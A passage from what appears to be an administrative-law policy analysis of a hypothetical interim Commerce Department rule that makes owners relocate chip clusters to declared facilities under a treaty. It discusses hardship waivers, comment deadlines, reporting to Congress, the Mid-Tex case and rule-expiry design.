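Hardship waivers would most help owners whom the rule covered by accident. The hospital could apply on day 1 and receive an answer by day 11. If Commerce refused, the hospital would still have until day 106 to file its transfer plan. If Commerce granted the waiver, it could let the hospital move later than other owners, but not past the treaty deadline unless the hospital's site qualified as a declared facility. Individual waivers would probably not have to go to Congress as new rules, because the Congressional Review Act excludes rules for particular parties. Publishing the reasons for each decision, without confidential details, would make it harder to favor well-connected companies.

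Answers to comments would be most useful before relocation begins. Commerce would have 15 days between the close of comments and day 75, which is enough time to deal with a receiving facility that lacked power but perhaps not with every objection to the compensation formula. ACUS advised that agencies should always take comments after an interim rule, respond to them and make any necessary changes (Federal Register, 1995). Section 553 places no general duty to do so on an agency with a valid exemption, so Congress would need to write one into the statute.

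A fixed date for the final rule gives owners a deadline to hold the agency to. The American Bar Association's 2016 proposal would require an agency that missed its target date to explain why and set a new one, but would not let anyone sue over whether the explanation was adequate. Reports to Congress could also help hold the agency to account by listing unanswered comments, pending waivers and the number of clusters moved, and could cover evasion in a classified annex.

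These commitments might also help in court. In *Mid-Tex*, then-Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg warned that if courts tolerate temporary rules, agencies may delay permanent ones. The energy regulator won partly because it convinced the court it was not stalling. Commerce could make the same argument more easily if it had published a schedule and kept to it.

Expiry is the strongest incentive for Commerce to finalize an interim rule, but also the most dangerous, because a lapse would release the chips. Squillace suggests that an interim rule should normally expire within a year of the close of comments unless the agency finalizes it, which would be day 425 on this calendar. To avoid releasing the chips, Congress could let only Commerce's own choices lapse, such as a threshold stricter than the treaty's or a reporting duty that the treaty did not require. The basic duty to keep covered clusters in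 declared facilities would continue.
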